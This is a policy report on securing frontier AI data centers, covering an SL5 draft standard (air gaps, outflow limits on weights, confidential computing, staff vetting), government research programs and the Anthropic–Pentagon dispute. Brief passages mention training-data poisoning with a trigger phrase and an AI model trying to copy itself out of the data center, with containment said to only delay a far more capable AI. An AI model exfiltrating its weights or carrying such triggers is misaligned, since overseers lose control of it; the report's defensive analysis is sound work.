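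| Quarterly attacks | Secrets; legal powers | Hire testers for less advanced attacks |
| Threat intelligence | Secrets; legal powers | Share what they see on their own systems |

The projects that depend most on the state are the attacks, the threat intelligence, parts of staff screening and the release of protective technology. Most of these are not really research. The first three are services, and the last depends on an official deciding to share what an agency already knows. Companies could do much of the research if somebody paid them. Other organizations could too. RAND funded its data-center design with its own income and donations.

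The program's scope therefore depends on what "cannot undertake alone" means. Few of Nevo's research projects qualify if it means only work that a company lacks the knowledge or legal power to do, but most qualify if it also includes work that no company will pay for. An agency would need to decide which meaning applies before choosing projects, since it could otherwise spend its budget on software that companies were able to write and not carry out the attacks.

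Companies could also share the cost, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. This would work best for software that all of them use. They would first have to agree on who pays and whether a company that contributes nothing may use the result.

### An example: checking servers for tampering

Suppose an AI company orders 10,000 servers, and a foreign intelligence service alters ten of them in transit. The service might change the firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine, or replace a chip with one containing a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan.

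The company can do a lot about changed firmware. It can seal shipments, record serial numbers and compare the firmware in each server with the manufacturer's original. It can also buy a product that does the comparison. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) advertises one that checks firmware against, by the seller's count, 15 million known good versions. Any such comparison can fail if spies have reached the manufacturer, because the "good" version may itself contain their changes.

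The Trojan is much harder to find, because the firmware on an altered server can be genuine. The company could take some servers apart and examine the chips, but this is slow and destroys the chips. If it picked 100 of the 10,000 servers at random, it would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of the ten altered ones. Its engineers might not recognize the extra circuit if they saw it, because the chip maker normally keeps the full design secret.

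An intelligence agency could tell the company where to look. The NSA might learn that the spies had access to one warehouse, through which 200 of the servers had passed. If all ten altered servers were among them and the company took apart 100 of the 200, those 100 would almost certainly include at least one altered server. The company could also keep all 200 out of its data center until it knew whether any had been altered.

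A national laboratory could then examine the suspect chips. With the chip maker's permission, it could remove the layers one at a time and compare them with the original design. It could also look for a sign of tampering that can be detected without destroying a chip, such as unusual power use, so that the company could check the rest of its chips. The laboratory might still miss something. In March 2026 the Air Force was looking for better protection against hardware Trojans, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force wants trusted computing using artificial intelligence* (2026).

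The company owns the servers, and the chip's maker owns its design. The government would control the intelligence about the warehouse and might forbid the company to warn its rivals. If the laboratory and the company invented a new test together, their contract would settle who owned it. Under a cooperative research agreement, the company could choose an exclusive license to the test for an agreed range of uses, and the government would keep its own license. A better contract would let every AI company and server manufacturer use the test for a reasonable fee, because otherwise spies who failed at one company could try the same trick at another.

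### Objections to a government program

Engineers without security clearances may be unable to use classified results. DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026), a top-secret program on AI and cybersecurity, shows how restrictive classified research can be. An organization preparing a proposal could normally request access for at most 12 people, not counting security staff. Those people had to be US citizens with top-secret clearances, and they needed an approved secure facility to work in. Many AI companies would have trouble meeting these conditions with the engineers who know their systems best.

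Supporters can reply that engineers can often use a result without knowing the secret behind it. For example, they can install a shielded cabinet or run a pass-or-fail test without learning which attack it is for. This protects the secret only if spies cannot discover it by studying the product. They may be able to do so with protective technology, which would explain why agencies have held some of it back. Agencies should therefore decide what they are willing to release before a company commits staff to a joint project.

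Agencies may also know too little about AI data centers, or work too slowly. Ladish thought most of the best defensive engineers were at technology companies, which can pay more than the government. Mitch and colleagues warned that AI might outpace NIST's careful process for writing standards, although NIST is trying out quicker early drafts. Bordeaux is due to take three years after a three-month startup period, and an AI company could replace much of its hardware in that time.

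The national laboratories are a partial answer, because they run some of the world's largest computers. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. But a scientific supercomputer has different users and software from a commercial AI cluster, and Thiergart cautioned that some government methods might not suit the industry. Ladish therefore wanted the two sides to work together, combining the agencies' knowledge of attackers with the companies' knowledge of the systems.

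Working together creates its own security risks. CSIS warned that sharing data among laboratories, companies and universities gives hackers more ways in, and that they will choose the partner with the weakest defenses. More seriously, it warned that if hackers looking for commercial AI secrets broke into a laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, the government might think they were after the weapons and respond far more strongly.

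The third objection is that taxpayers would be helping some of the richest companies in the world. DARPA, for example, does not expect most companies outside the traditional defense industry to share the costs of Bordeaux. Nevo's argument about a wartime back door is a good but partial reply, because if the public would suffer most of the harm, it has a reason to pay for some of the protection. That justifies public money for research that every company can use, but it is a much weaker reason to give one company a secure building. Nevo avoided part of this problem by proposing that the government own the full-scale sites. The government could also charge companies rent.

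### What the government has funded so far

As far as is publicly known, the government has not adopted the sprint as a whole. But Nevo thought each project was worth doing on its own, and agencies have funded some related research.

DARPA's Bordeaux program may be the closest match to the proposed national program, but it is hard to tell because little about it is public. DARPA asked for proposals on cybersecurity, AI models and AI hardware by May 15, 2026, and expected to choose several. It has publicly described the subject only as "cyber security performance in AI", which could mean protecting AI systems, using them to hack, or both. *March briefings set for top-secret program blending cyber security and artificial intelligence* (Keller, 2026) reported that no further details were public.

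A smaller Pentagon project clearly concerns AI hardware. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes GUARD, which combines existing security technology with NVIDIA's commercial chips. Its goals include stopping theft of critical information and protecting a chip while it starts up. The Pentagon wants GUARD for computers in the field, but some of the work might be useful in data centers, which also use NVIDIA's chips.

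The Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory set up an institute for data-center research in early 2026. It will study supply chains and how to design cybersecurity into equipment, according to FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission*. But ExecutiveGov's *ORNL Establishes Next Generation Data Centers Institute to Tackle AI Energy Demands* lists cybersecurity as only one of six research areas, and most of the others are about power and cooling.

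Much larger programs have other aims:

- The 2025 budget law gave the Energy Department $150 million to work with companies on AI models for science, CSIS reported.
- The Genesis Mission, the department's program for using AI in science, chose nearly 300 projects in July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). One of the program's 26 challenges is to make new data-center technology secure and manageable, so a few projects may be relevant. In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 projects on subjects such as fusion and enzymes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.
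- AI-FORTS, another Energy Department program, protects energy systems from attacks that use AI and secures the AI inside those systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*.
- AI Forge, announced in June by DARPA and NSF, is meant to make AI more reliable, understandable and secure for national security users, according to NSF. That is mostly about how models behave.
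- IARPA (2026), the research agency of the intelligence community, started five AI programs in April. Their subjects include maps, coded language and the diagnosis of neurological conditions, according to an unofficial summary, k4i's *IARPA Launches Five AI Programs Under Accelerated Framework*.

NIST, which Trump left out of the partnerships in section 4(c), has produced the most direct public research on AI data-center security. It has published a draft study, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, and held a two-day workshop on the subject in July 2026. According to the agenda from NIST (2026), an official from the DNI's office gave opening remarks, and the speakers came from Amazon's cloud business, RAND and Oak Ridge, among others. One session covered supply chains, and in another Thiergart presented her task force's proposed requirements for SL5 data centers.

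## A draft standard for data centers that could resist the strongest attackers

The task force that Thiergart co-leads has turned SL5, RAND's highest security level, into a list of requirements. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart and colleagues, is dated March 2026 and appeared as a paper in May. It is a version 0.1 draft and covers only part of what a data center would need, but it is the most detailed public account of what a company would have to build, what its researchers would have to give up, and where the company might need government help.

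### Who wrote it, and why it starts with the slowest work

Thiergart runs the nonprofit task force with Philip Reiner, the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organization. By the time of the draft, about 100 people were helping with the technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-center operators. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists chip providers among the participants. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security, and Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA. According to the draft, these people do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement makes the requirements more practical, though the companies also have an interest in keeping them affordable.

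The task force wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The standard is intended mainly for a company that has almost fully automated its AI research, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Such a company would earn more from its models' internal research than from selling access to them. Spies would want the models more, and the company could better afford to withhold them from the public.

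If automation takes longer, a company that followed the draft would have spent a lot of money early. But a company that waited could not catch up in six months. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it cannot easily shield a finished building or add a security feature to a chip already in production. The first version of the standard therefore concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff programs that take years to prepare.

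Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They want to protect the weights, the research behind them, and the models' inputs and outputs. Unlike RAND's study of weights, the draft covers sabotage as well as theft. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data center as a kind of disloyal insider, but leaves measures aimed specifically at such models to later versions. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said strong containment could only delay an AI far more capable than people.

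The requirements are written as additions to NIST's general catalog of security controls, so a company that already uses the catalog can see what SL5 would change.

### A building that gives nothing away

A spy outside a data center could pick up radio signals from its computers or measure changes in their power use. One who got closer might hide a microphone or follow an employee through a door. The draft standard addresses these threats by adapting the DNI's rules for building the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence.

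The draft standard would require everything with a network path to the protected models to be inside a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling would form a closed, soundproofed shell, with no windows unless safety codes required them. Shielding would keep radio signals in, and separate power equipment would hide changes in electricity use. People would enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. Guards would have five minutes to respond to an alarm if sensitive material was in the open, or 15 if it was locked away.

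Servers that process the most sensitive models also go into shielded cabinets, which weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The authors are not sure that cabinets inside a shielded building need to weaken signals that much.

Current data centers fall far short of such a standard. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) found that governments and industry had mostly treated AI data centers like any others, without separate cybersecurity requirements. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concluded that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training.

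Researchers would have to leave their phones outside and do without video calls, and they could not work on the protected network from home. But they would not have to live near the data center. Thiergart had warned that few engineers would agree to move to the desert, and the draft lets a company build a Red Zone elsewhere, such as in its San Francisco office, and connect it to the data center.

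The company's own security chief would certify the building, whereas the government normally accredits its own buildings. The paper asks whether this gives any real assurance. That is a fair question, because the security chief might have to delay opening a very expensive building against the wishes of the people who pay for it.

### A network with no connection to the outside

Remote hackers need a path from the internet to the weights. The draft removes that path by requiring the protected network to be "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to any outside network. The protected network contains smaller areas called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those that train and run the models. Each enclave contains as little software as possible, because every extra program may have a flaw that an intruder could use.

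Suppose a researcher wants to try a new training method:

1. She writes the code in the wider protected network and tries it on a less sensitive model.
2. Other staff test and review the code.
3. The company adds a cryptographic signature, which proves that nobody has changed the code since the review.
4. The enclave checks the signature and runs the code on the protected model.
5. The results come back to her through a narrow link.

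She cannot open a coding session inside the enclave and experiment with the weights directly. If her code fails there, she has to fix it outside and send it through testing and signing again, so a correction that now takes minutes could take much longer. The draft does not estimate the delay. To limit it, the draft allows people and AI systems to run unreviewed code in confined parts of the wider network, where it cannot reach the weights.

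The SL5 draft's restriction on training at several sites could be even more expensive. Each enclave must fit in one facility and cannot connect directly to an enclave elsewhere, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Companies can already combine distant data centers to train one model, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary of NIST's draft study, notes that attackers could intercept the traffic between such sites.

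The paper accepts that this might make training across several sites impossible. It speculates that some forms of multi-site training could continue if the sites exchanged drives containing updates once a day. Otherwise, a company with chips in three states could not use them all to train one protected model, and would need a much larger single site.

The wider network can span several buildings. At each link, traffic passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. It is still uncertain whether this would stop the most capable states.

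A spy could also hide an attack in data that the company collects for training, perhaps to make the model misbehave when given a certain phrase. The draft therefore requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area while software screens it and people review what the software flags. The draft acknowledges that no known screening method works reliably against a sophisticated attacker. Researchers would wait longer for new data and still could not be sure it was safe.

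### How a limit on outflow protects the weights

The model's answers have to leave the enclave to reach the people and programs that use them, and an intruder could try to send the weights out the same way. The draft therefore requires a hardware limit on how much data can leave each second, which hacked software cannot raise. The limit slows a theft even if nobody notices it. It relies on the weights being far larger than the answers, so that a rate high enough for the answers is too low to send out the weights quickly.

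The authors give no figure for the limit, which each company would set according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. A simple calculation gives an idea of what is possible. Assume that a model has one trillion weights and that each takes up two bytes. The whole model is then two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time it takes to leave is its size divided by the rate of outflow:

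- At 10 gigabits per second, a speed that ordinary data-center equipment can reach, the model would leave in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.
- At 160 kilobits per second, it would take 100 million seconds, or a little over three years. By then the model would probably be out of date.

The slower rate leaves little room for legitimate use. Assume that a model writes 50 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user and that a token takes up four bytes. Each answer then needs 1,600 bits per second, so a limit of 160 kilobits allows only 100 answers at a time. To serve more users, the company has to raise the limit:

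| Answers at the same time | Outflow needed | Time for the whole model to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 kilobits per second | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1.6 megabits per second | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 16 megabits per second | 12 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 gigabits per second | 2.8 hours |

A limit on the data leaving a data center has to be high enough to serve the model's users. With ten times as many users, an attacker could therefore steal the model's weights in a tenth of the time, whatever the model's size. Such a limit can protect a model that a few hundred researchers use, but it does little for a popular chatbot.

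The times in the table assume that the thief uses the whole link, which would block everyone's answers and be noticed. A thief who could hide in only 1 percent of the traffic would need 100 times as long, which is 12 days even with a million users. But a thief might accept a less accurate copy of the model. If half a byte per weight were enough, all the times in the table would fall to a quarter of their length, and three years would become less than ten months. A company should base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

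Keeping the public out does not fully solve the problem, because the heaviest users at an SL5 site might be AI agents doing research. If 10,000 of them received answers continuously, the company would need the 12-day limit. The draft suggests ways to send less, such as keeping a model's written reasoning in the enclave and releasing only its conclusions. If the reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, the same limit would allow ten times as many answers. The protected model could also write a general plan for an experiment and let weaker models outside the enclave work out the details.

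Researchers would notice the limit most when they studied how a model works internally, because this work can produce huge amounts of data. They would have to do the analysis inside the enclave, with signed code, and take out only a summary.

The limit on outgoing data doesn't protect algorithmic insights, because a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would leave in half a second at 160 kilobits per second. The limit also doesn't apply to the encrypted drives, any of which might hold an entire model. The draft therefore requires two people to approve sensitive operations on protected models, and at least one of them must be among the company's most thoroughly vetted staff.

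### Chips that keep secrets from their own servers

AI chips, or accelerators, work inside servers controlled by an ordinary processor, called the host. A hacker who takes over the host, or a dishonest administrator, may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Under the draft, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator. When the accelerator starts, it checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature.
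2. It uses the key to sign a statement of which chip it is and what software it runs. Engineers call this "attestation".
3. The system that holds the encrypted weights checks the statement before it sends them.
4. The accelerator blocks the host from part of its memory, decrypts the weights there and does the calculation.
5. It encrypts the results before the host can reach that memory again.

The host moves the data around but never sees it unencrypted. Accelerators that work together also encrypt what they send each other.

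Current products offer some of this but fall short of SL5. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, a protected area in the host processor controls the memory isolation and code checks, so the accelerator depends on the device it is supposed to be protected from. Host processors also have flaws. Lee mentions four that the chip maker AMD reported in July 2025, which could let hackers infer information from the timing of a processor's operations.

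Current products also cannot stop someone from leaking data by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. The accelerator could accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the company could merge operations into larger blocks and check each block as a whole. It could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but its engineers would have more work whenever they wanted the chips to do something new. Nobody knows yet whether either method is practical for training.

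Tamper-resistant hardware protects a chip from someone with physical access to it. For example, the chip might erase its secret keys when sensors detect an attempt to open it. Many security chips protect only the keys, but an accelerator has to decrypt the weights to use them, so its computing cores and memory need protection too. Tamper resistance for accelerators is less mature than confidential computing. Makers of commercial accelerators generally don't design them to resist physical attacks, and the draft standard sets a goal without specifying how to reach it. IAPS noted that independent researchers also struggle to study the chips' emissions because the designs are secret.

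None of these features would help if a spy altered the chip during manufacturing. Under the draft, chip makers would guard against tampering from the design stage onward, and AI companies would test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. For other parts, the draft mostly applies existing NIST guidance, such as using several suppliers and holding subcontractors to the same rules.

AI companies have to ask for security features before a chip maker finalizes its design, years before the chips arrive. Suitable accelerators may not be available in time. A company without them in 2028 could fall short of SL5 even if its building and network were excellent.

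### Who may go near the weights

Foreign intelligence services can bribe, threaten or plant employees, and an air gap does not stop someone who is allowed inside. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access it gives to protected models and important security systems.

All staff would fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the company would check their answers against sources it can lawfully use. Employees at the third level would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth level, they would also have to report travel, and the company would interview them and their references. The fifth level is for "custodians" of the weights, who would face intensive monitoring and restrictions after they leave. The company would repeat its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every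 13 months at the highest.

Only people at the fifth level could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people would have to be there at all times. Every terminal on the protected network has to be in a Red Zone, even in a city office. Taken literally, these rules mean an ordinary researcher would need either the strictest vetting in the company or a constant escort, and a company with hundreds of researchers might find neither practical. The next version of the standard may need a separate rule for offices where nobody has direct access to the weights.

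A company could use this system without waiting for government clearances. It might also be able to approve foreign engineers, although the authors have not decided how to check them to an equivalent standard. Laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit the monitoring.

The draft standard describes the system as the strongest that private companies can feasibly run, but probably still not enough. It suggests that companies may need classified contracts, information from agencies or new legal powers.

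### A small pilot to find out what it costs

The draft does not estimate what SL5 would cost, and a trial may be the only way to get a good estimate. In May 2026 Rosen and Covino proposed that the government and industry set up a small "secure inference" pilot. Inference, or running a finished model, is easier to protect than training because the software can stay the same for longer. The White House would coordinate the project with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI. Rosen and Covino also proposed speeding up work on standards and prioritizing research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware.

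The pilot's purpose would be to test the feasibility and cost of advanced security measures. Rosen and Covino did not specify what it should measure, but the SL5 draft suggests several useful questions:

- How much more does an answer cost than at an ordinary data center?
- How many people can use the model before the company has to raise the outflow limit?
- How long does an urgent software fix take to reach the isolated servers?
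- Can government testers get a dummy model out without anyone noticing?

A draft standard could start from the design RAND published in August for an SL5 site that runs only finished models. RAND recommended such sites for pilots, national security work and emergency work. The design calls for formal verification of the most important components. Its fixed software and restricted physical access would suit a trial but make it a poor template for a busy commercial site.

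Rosen and Covino gave no budget, location or start date for their pilot, and it is unclear whether any agency has taken it up. Anthropic's prototype of its main workflows could provide some information about lost productivity, but not about the cost of a shielded building.

### The government's own high-security facilities

In section 4(b) of NSPM-11, Trump ordered a "roadmap" for giving the national security agencies enough computing power. The White House science adviser and the budget director had 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to write it with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA. According to the White House text, the roadmap should include building advanced, high-security AI computing facilities and setting up a "test range" for national security uses of AI. The memorandum does not define the test range, which could be for trying out military AI, attacking AI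 systems, or both.

The memorandum only required the officials to write a plan, and any construction depends on money from Congress. The White House fact sheet overstated this order when it described the memorandum as "driving the buildout" of such facilities. The officials did not have to publish the plan, and it is unclear whether they finished it on time.

These facilities would serve government agencies, but they could indirectly help AI companies protect their models. The government would be another large customer for secure accelerators, which would give chip makers more reason to design them. Government engineers would also have to power and cool thousands of chips in a shielded building, and could share what they learned.

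A less noticed order, in section 5(f) of the memorandum, might be more useful. It gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the DNI until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, including ways to verify that high-security AI systems meet their requirements. The memorandum calls for publishing the methods only "where appropriate", but if the agencies shared them, an outside tester could use them to check a company's data center, and the company would not have to rely on its own security chief's approval.

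NIST is working on public guidelines, but they don't yet cover as much as the SL5 draft. Its draft study, open for comments until September 25, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers, and staff to a related project.

### What a company could begin now

A company could start implementing most of the SL5 draft without waiting for the government. The table separates that work from the parts where an agency has something the company lacks.

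| Requirement | What a company could begin now | What an agency could add |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Choose sites and design them using the DNI's published rules | Independent inspection, and advice on how much shielding is enough |
| Isolated network | Separate the systems, sign code and install two encryption devices | Stronger devices that the NSA certifies |
| Outflow limit | Install the hardware and set a limit | Realistic attempts to get data out |
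| Accelerators | Put security features into contracts with chip makers and test samples | Access to trusted chip factories, and warnings about tampering |
| Staff | Set up the five levels and the two-person rules | Checks of records that employers cannot see |

The contracts with chip makers are the most urgent, because a company that misses one generation of chips has to wait for the next. An outflow limit is probably the best early investment, because it does not require a new kind of chip or a special building, and a company could first use it for internal models with few users. The company would learn how much data its researchers need to take out, which would help it decide how large an enclave to build.

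Staff vetting depends most on the agencies, since employers cannot buy access to intelligence files. Government contractors, however, can already use the stronger encryption devices, according to the paper, and a private company generally needs a government contract to use the government's trusted chip factories. An AI company that sells to the Pentagon may therefore be able to use devices and factories that a company without such contracts cannot.

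## Anthropic's dispute with the government and the NSA's other interests in AI models

The Pentagon barred Anthropic from its contracts in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using one of them, and in June Trump gave the agency a leading role in testing such models for their ability to hack. An AI company that asks the NSA for protection is therefore dealing with an agency that also has an interest in using and testing its models.

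### From a contract negotiation to a ban

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. They gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which also has the fullest account of the dispute.

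In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable to run weapons without human control. It objected to mass surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not have met its concern.

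On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the two limits. Lin observed that the first threat implies Anthropic is a danger to national security, while the second implies it is essential.

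Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

The Pentagon's main stated fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, switch it off or see what the Pentagon asks it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and it later dropped this part of its case.

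Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts reached opposite results, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision on sensitive military computer systems | A 2018 law on supply chains for federal purchases |
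| Must someone intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon violate Anthropic's right to free speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused. Lin had discussed one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found it unimportant because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

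The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, since a commander cannot plan around a tool that may refuse to work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly defended the Pentagon, arguing that a company may criticize the government but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers but objected to the much broader measures against Anthropic, which she considered punishment for the company's public criticism.

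Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

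As far as is publicly known, the ban was still in force at the start of December. On November 20 the Pentagon's Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a longer list than the two limits in the court record.

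### The clause on ending contracts

In June Trump turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy. Under section 3(b) of NSPM-11, national security agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a company could lose government work it does through another firm.

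One of those policies is that no company should be able to block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the military depends on. Trump did not explicitly mention limits on use, and limits like Anthropic's give a company no technical means of stopping anyone. An agency could still argue that a contract prevents a use by forbidding it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets the clause as an attempt to prevent a repeat of the Anthropic dispute. The word "repeatedly" suggests that one refusal would not be enough, but Trump did not specify how many would be.

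### The NSA as user and tester

In *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning*, Katz (2026) relays an Axios report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April, only weeks after the designation. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organizations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for wider release. Most of the other organizations used it to search their own systems for weaknesses, but Katz does not say how the NSA used it.

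The NSA's access was not guaranteed either. In late June, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5, a newer model they had been using, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

Trump had given the NSA another role in his June 2 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a voluntary review in three steps:

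1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A company can ask for this decision while a model is still in development.
3. The company can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The two sides can also choose those partners together.

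A draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A longer wait gives a company's rivals more time to release a similar model. It also gives the NSA more time to test the company's model and, if the terms allow, to use it before others can.

The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but the headline didn't make clear what kind of access. It could mean sending questions to a model on the company's own servers, or having a copy of the weights on a government machine. Sending questions adds little to the risk of theft, but a copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, and the company would have to rely on the government's security as well as its own.

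### When the NSA finds a flaw it could use

Suppose NSA specialists inspect an AI company's data center and find a previously unknown flaw in the software of its network switches. A foreign ministry that the NSA spies on uses the same switches. If the NSA tells the company, the manufacturer will probably fix the flaw for every customer, including the ministry. If the NSA keeps quiet, it can use the flaw for spying, but Chinese hackers may also find it and use it against the company.

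This conflict arises mostly with commercial products that many organizations use. If the specialists found a weak password or an unlocked door, they would have no reason to hide it, because the information would be useless against anyone else. The NSA could also advise the company to isolate the switches without explaining why. That would reduce the danger, but the company might ignore advice that was expensive to follow and came without a reason.

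With new AI models, agencies face this choice more often. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a few weeks of April and May, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. An agency with such a model can fix or collect far more flaws than before.

The government's response is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which Trump ordered in the same June 2 directive. The Treasury would lead it and consult the NSA and other agencies, and AI companies could take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would look for flaws in software, confirm them and coordinate how fixes are distributed.

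This is useful, and having the Treasury in charge may help because it does not need the flaws for spying abroad. But Trump did not order the NSA to hand over every flaw it finds, and an outsider could not easily tell whether the agency had withheld some. The NSA reportedly paid companies in the past to leave weaknesses unfixed. An AI company could address part of the problem with an agreement that requires the NSA to report, within a fixed number of days, every flaw it finds during the work.

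### What else access could be used for

People tell AI models about their health, their work and their politics, so a spy agency might want to read those conversations. How much it could learn depends on the kind of access it has. Testing an unreleased model reveals little about people, since the model has no public users yet. Monitoring a data center's network for intruders could reveal much more, such as who uses a model, when, and possibly what they ask.

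Two safeguards limit the government. The June 2 order sets conditions on access to models, covering confidentiality, use, disclosure and protection against insiders. In NSPM-11, Trump also barred national security agencies from using American AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". But the order's conditions cover only access to models, so a company that lets the NSA monitor its network would have to negotiate its own.

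EPIC, the privacy group that sued the NSA over its arrangement with Google, considers the protections in NSPM-11 far too weak. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the Biden memorandum came with a detailed framework that prohibited some uses of AI, listed others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. Trump canceled it and gave agencies little instruction on how to protect people's rights. EPIC also objects that the new text refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the Constitution and privacy law also protect many noncitizens in the United States.

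The objection about citizens matters at AI companies because many of their engineers are foreign. The objection about the missing framework is more serious, because a ban on unlawful surveillance covers only what the law already prohibits. If Anthropic is right that the law has not kept up with AI, an agency could learn a great deal about Americans from records it may lawfully collect, without breaking any rules.

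An agency could also use its help to bargain with a company. An official might hint that the company would get faster warnings about hackers if it gave the NSA earlier access to its next model. No published account shows that this has happened, but Hegseth's conduct in February is evidence that officials will use unrelated powers to win a dispute about how a model may be used. On March 4, the day after he signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was an unacceptable risk. The designation looks more like pressure in a negotiation.

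The government responds that taking part is voluntary. In his June 2 order, Trump specified that nothing in the review section authorizes a licensing or approval requirement for new models. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argued that the president could not have gone further without Congress, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). He sees no obvious basis in existing national security laws for forcing a company to submit a model.

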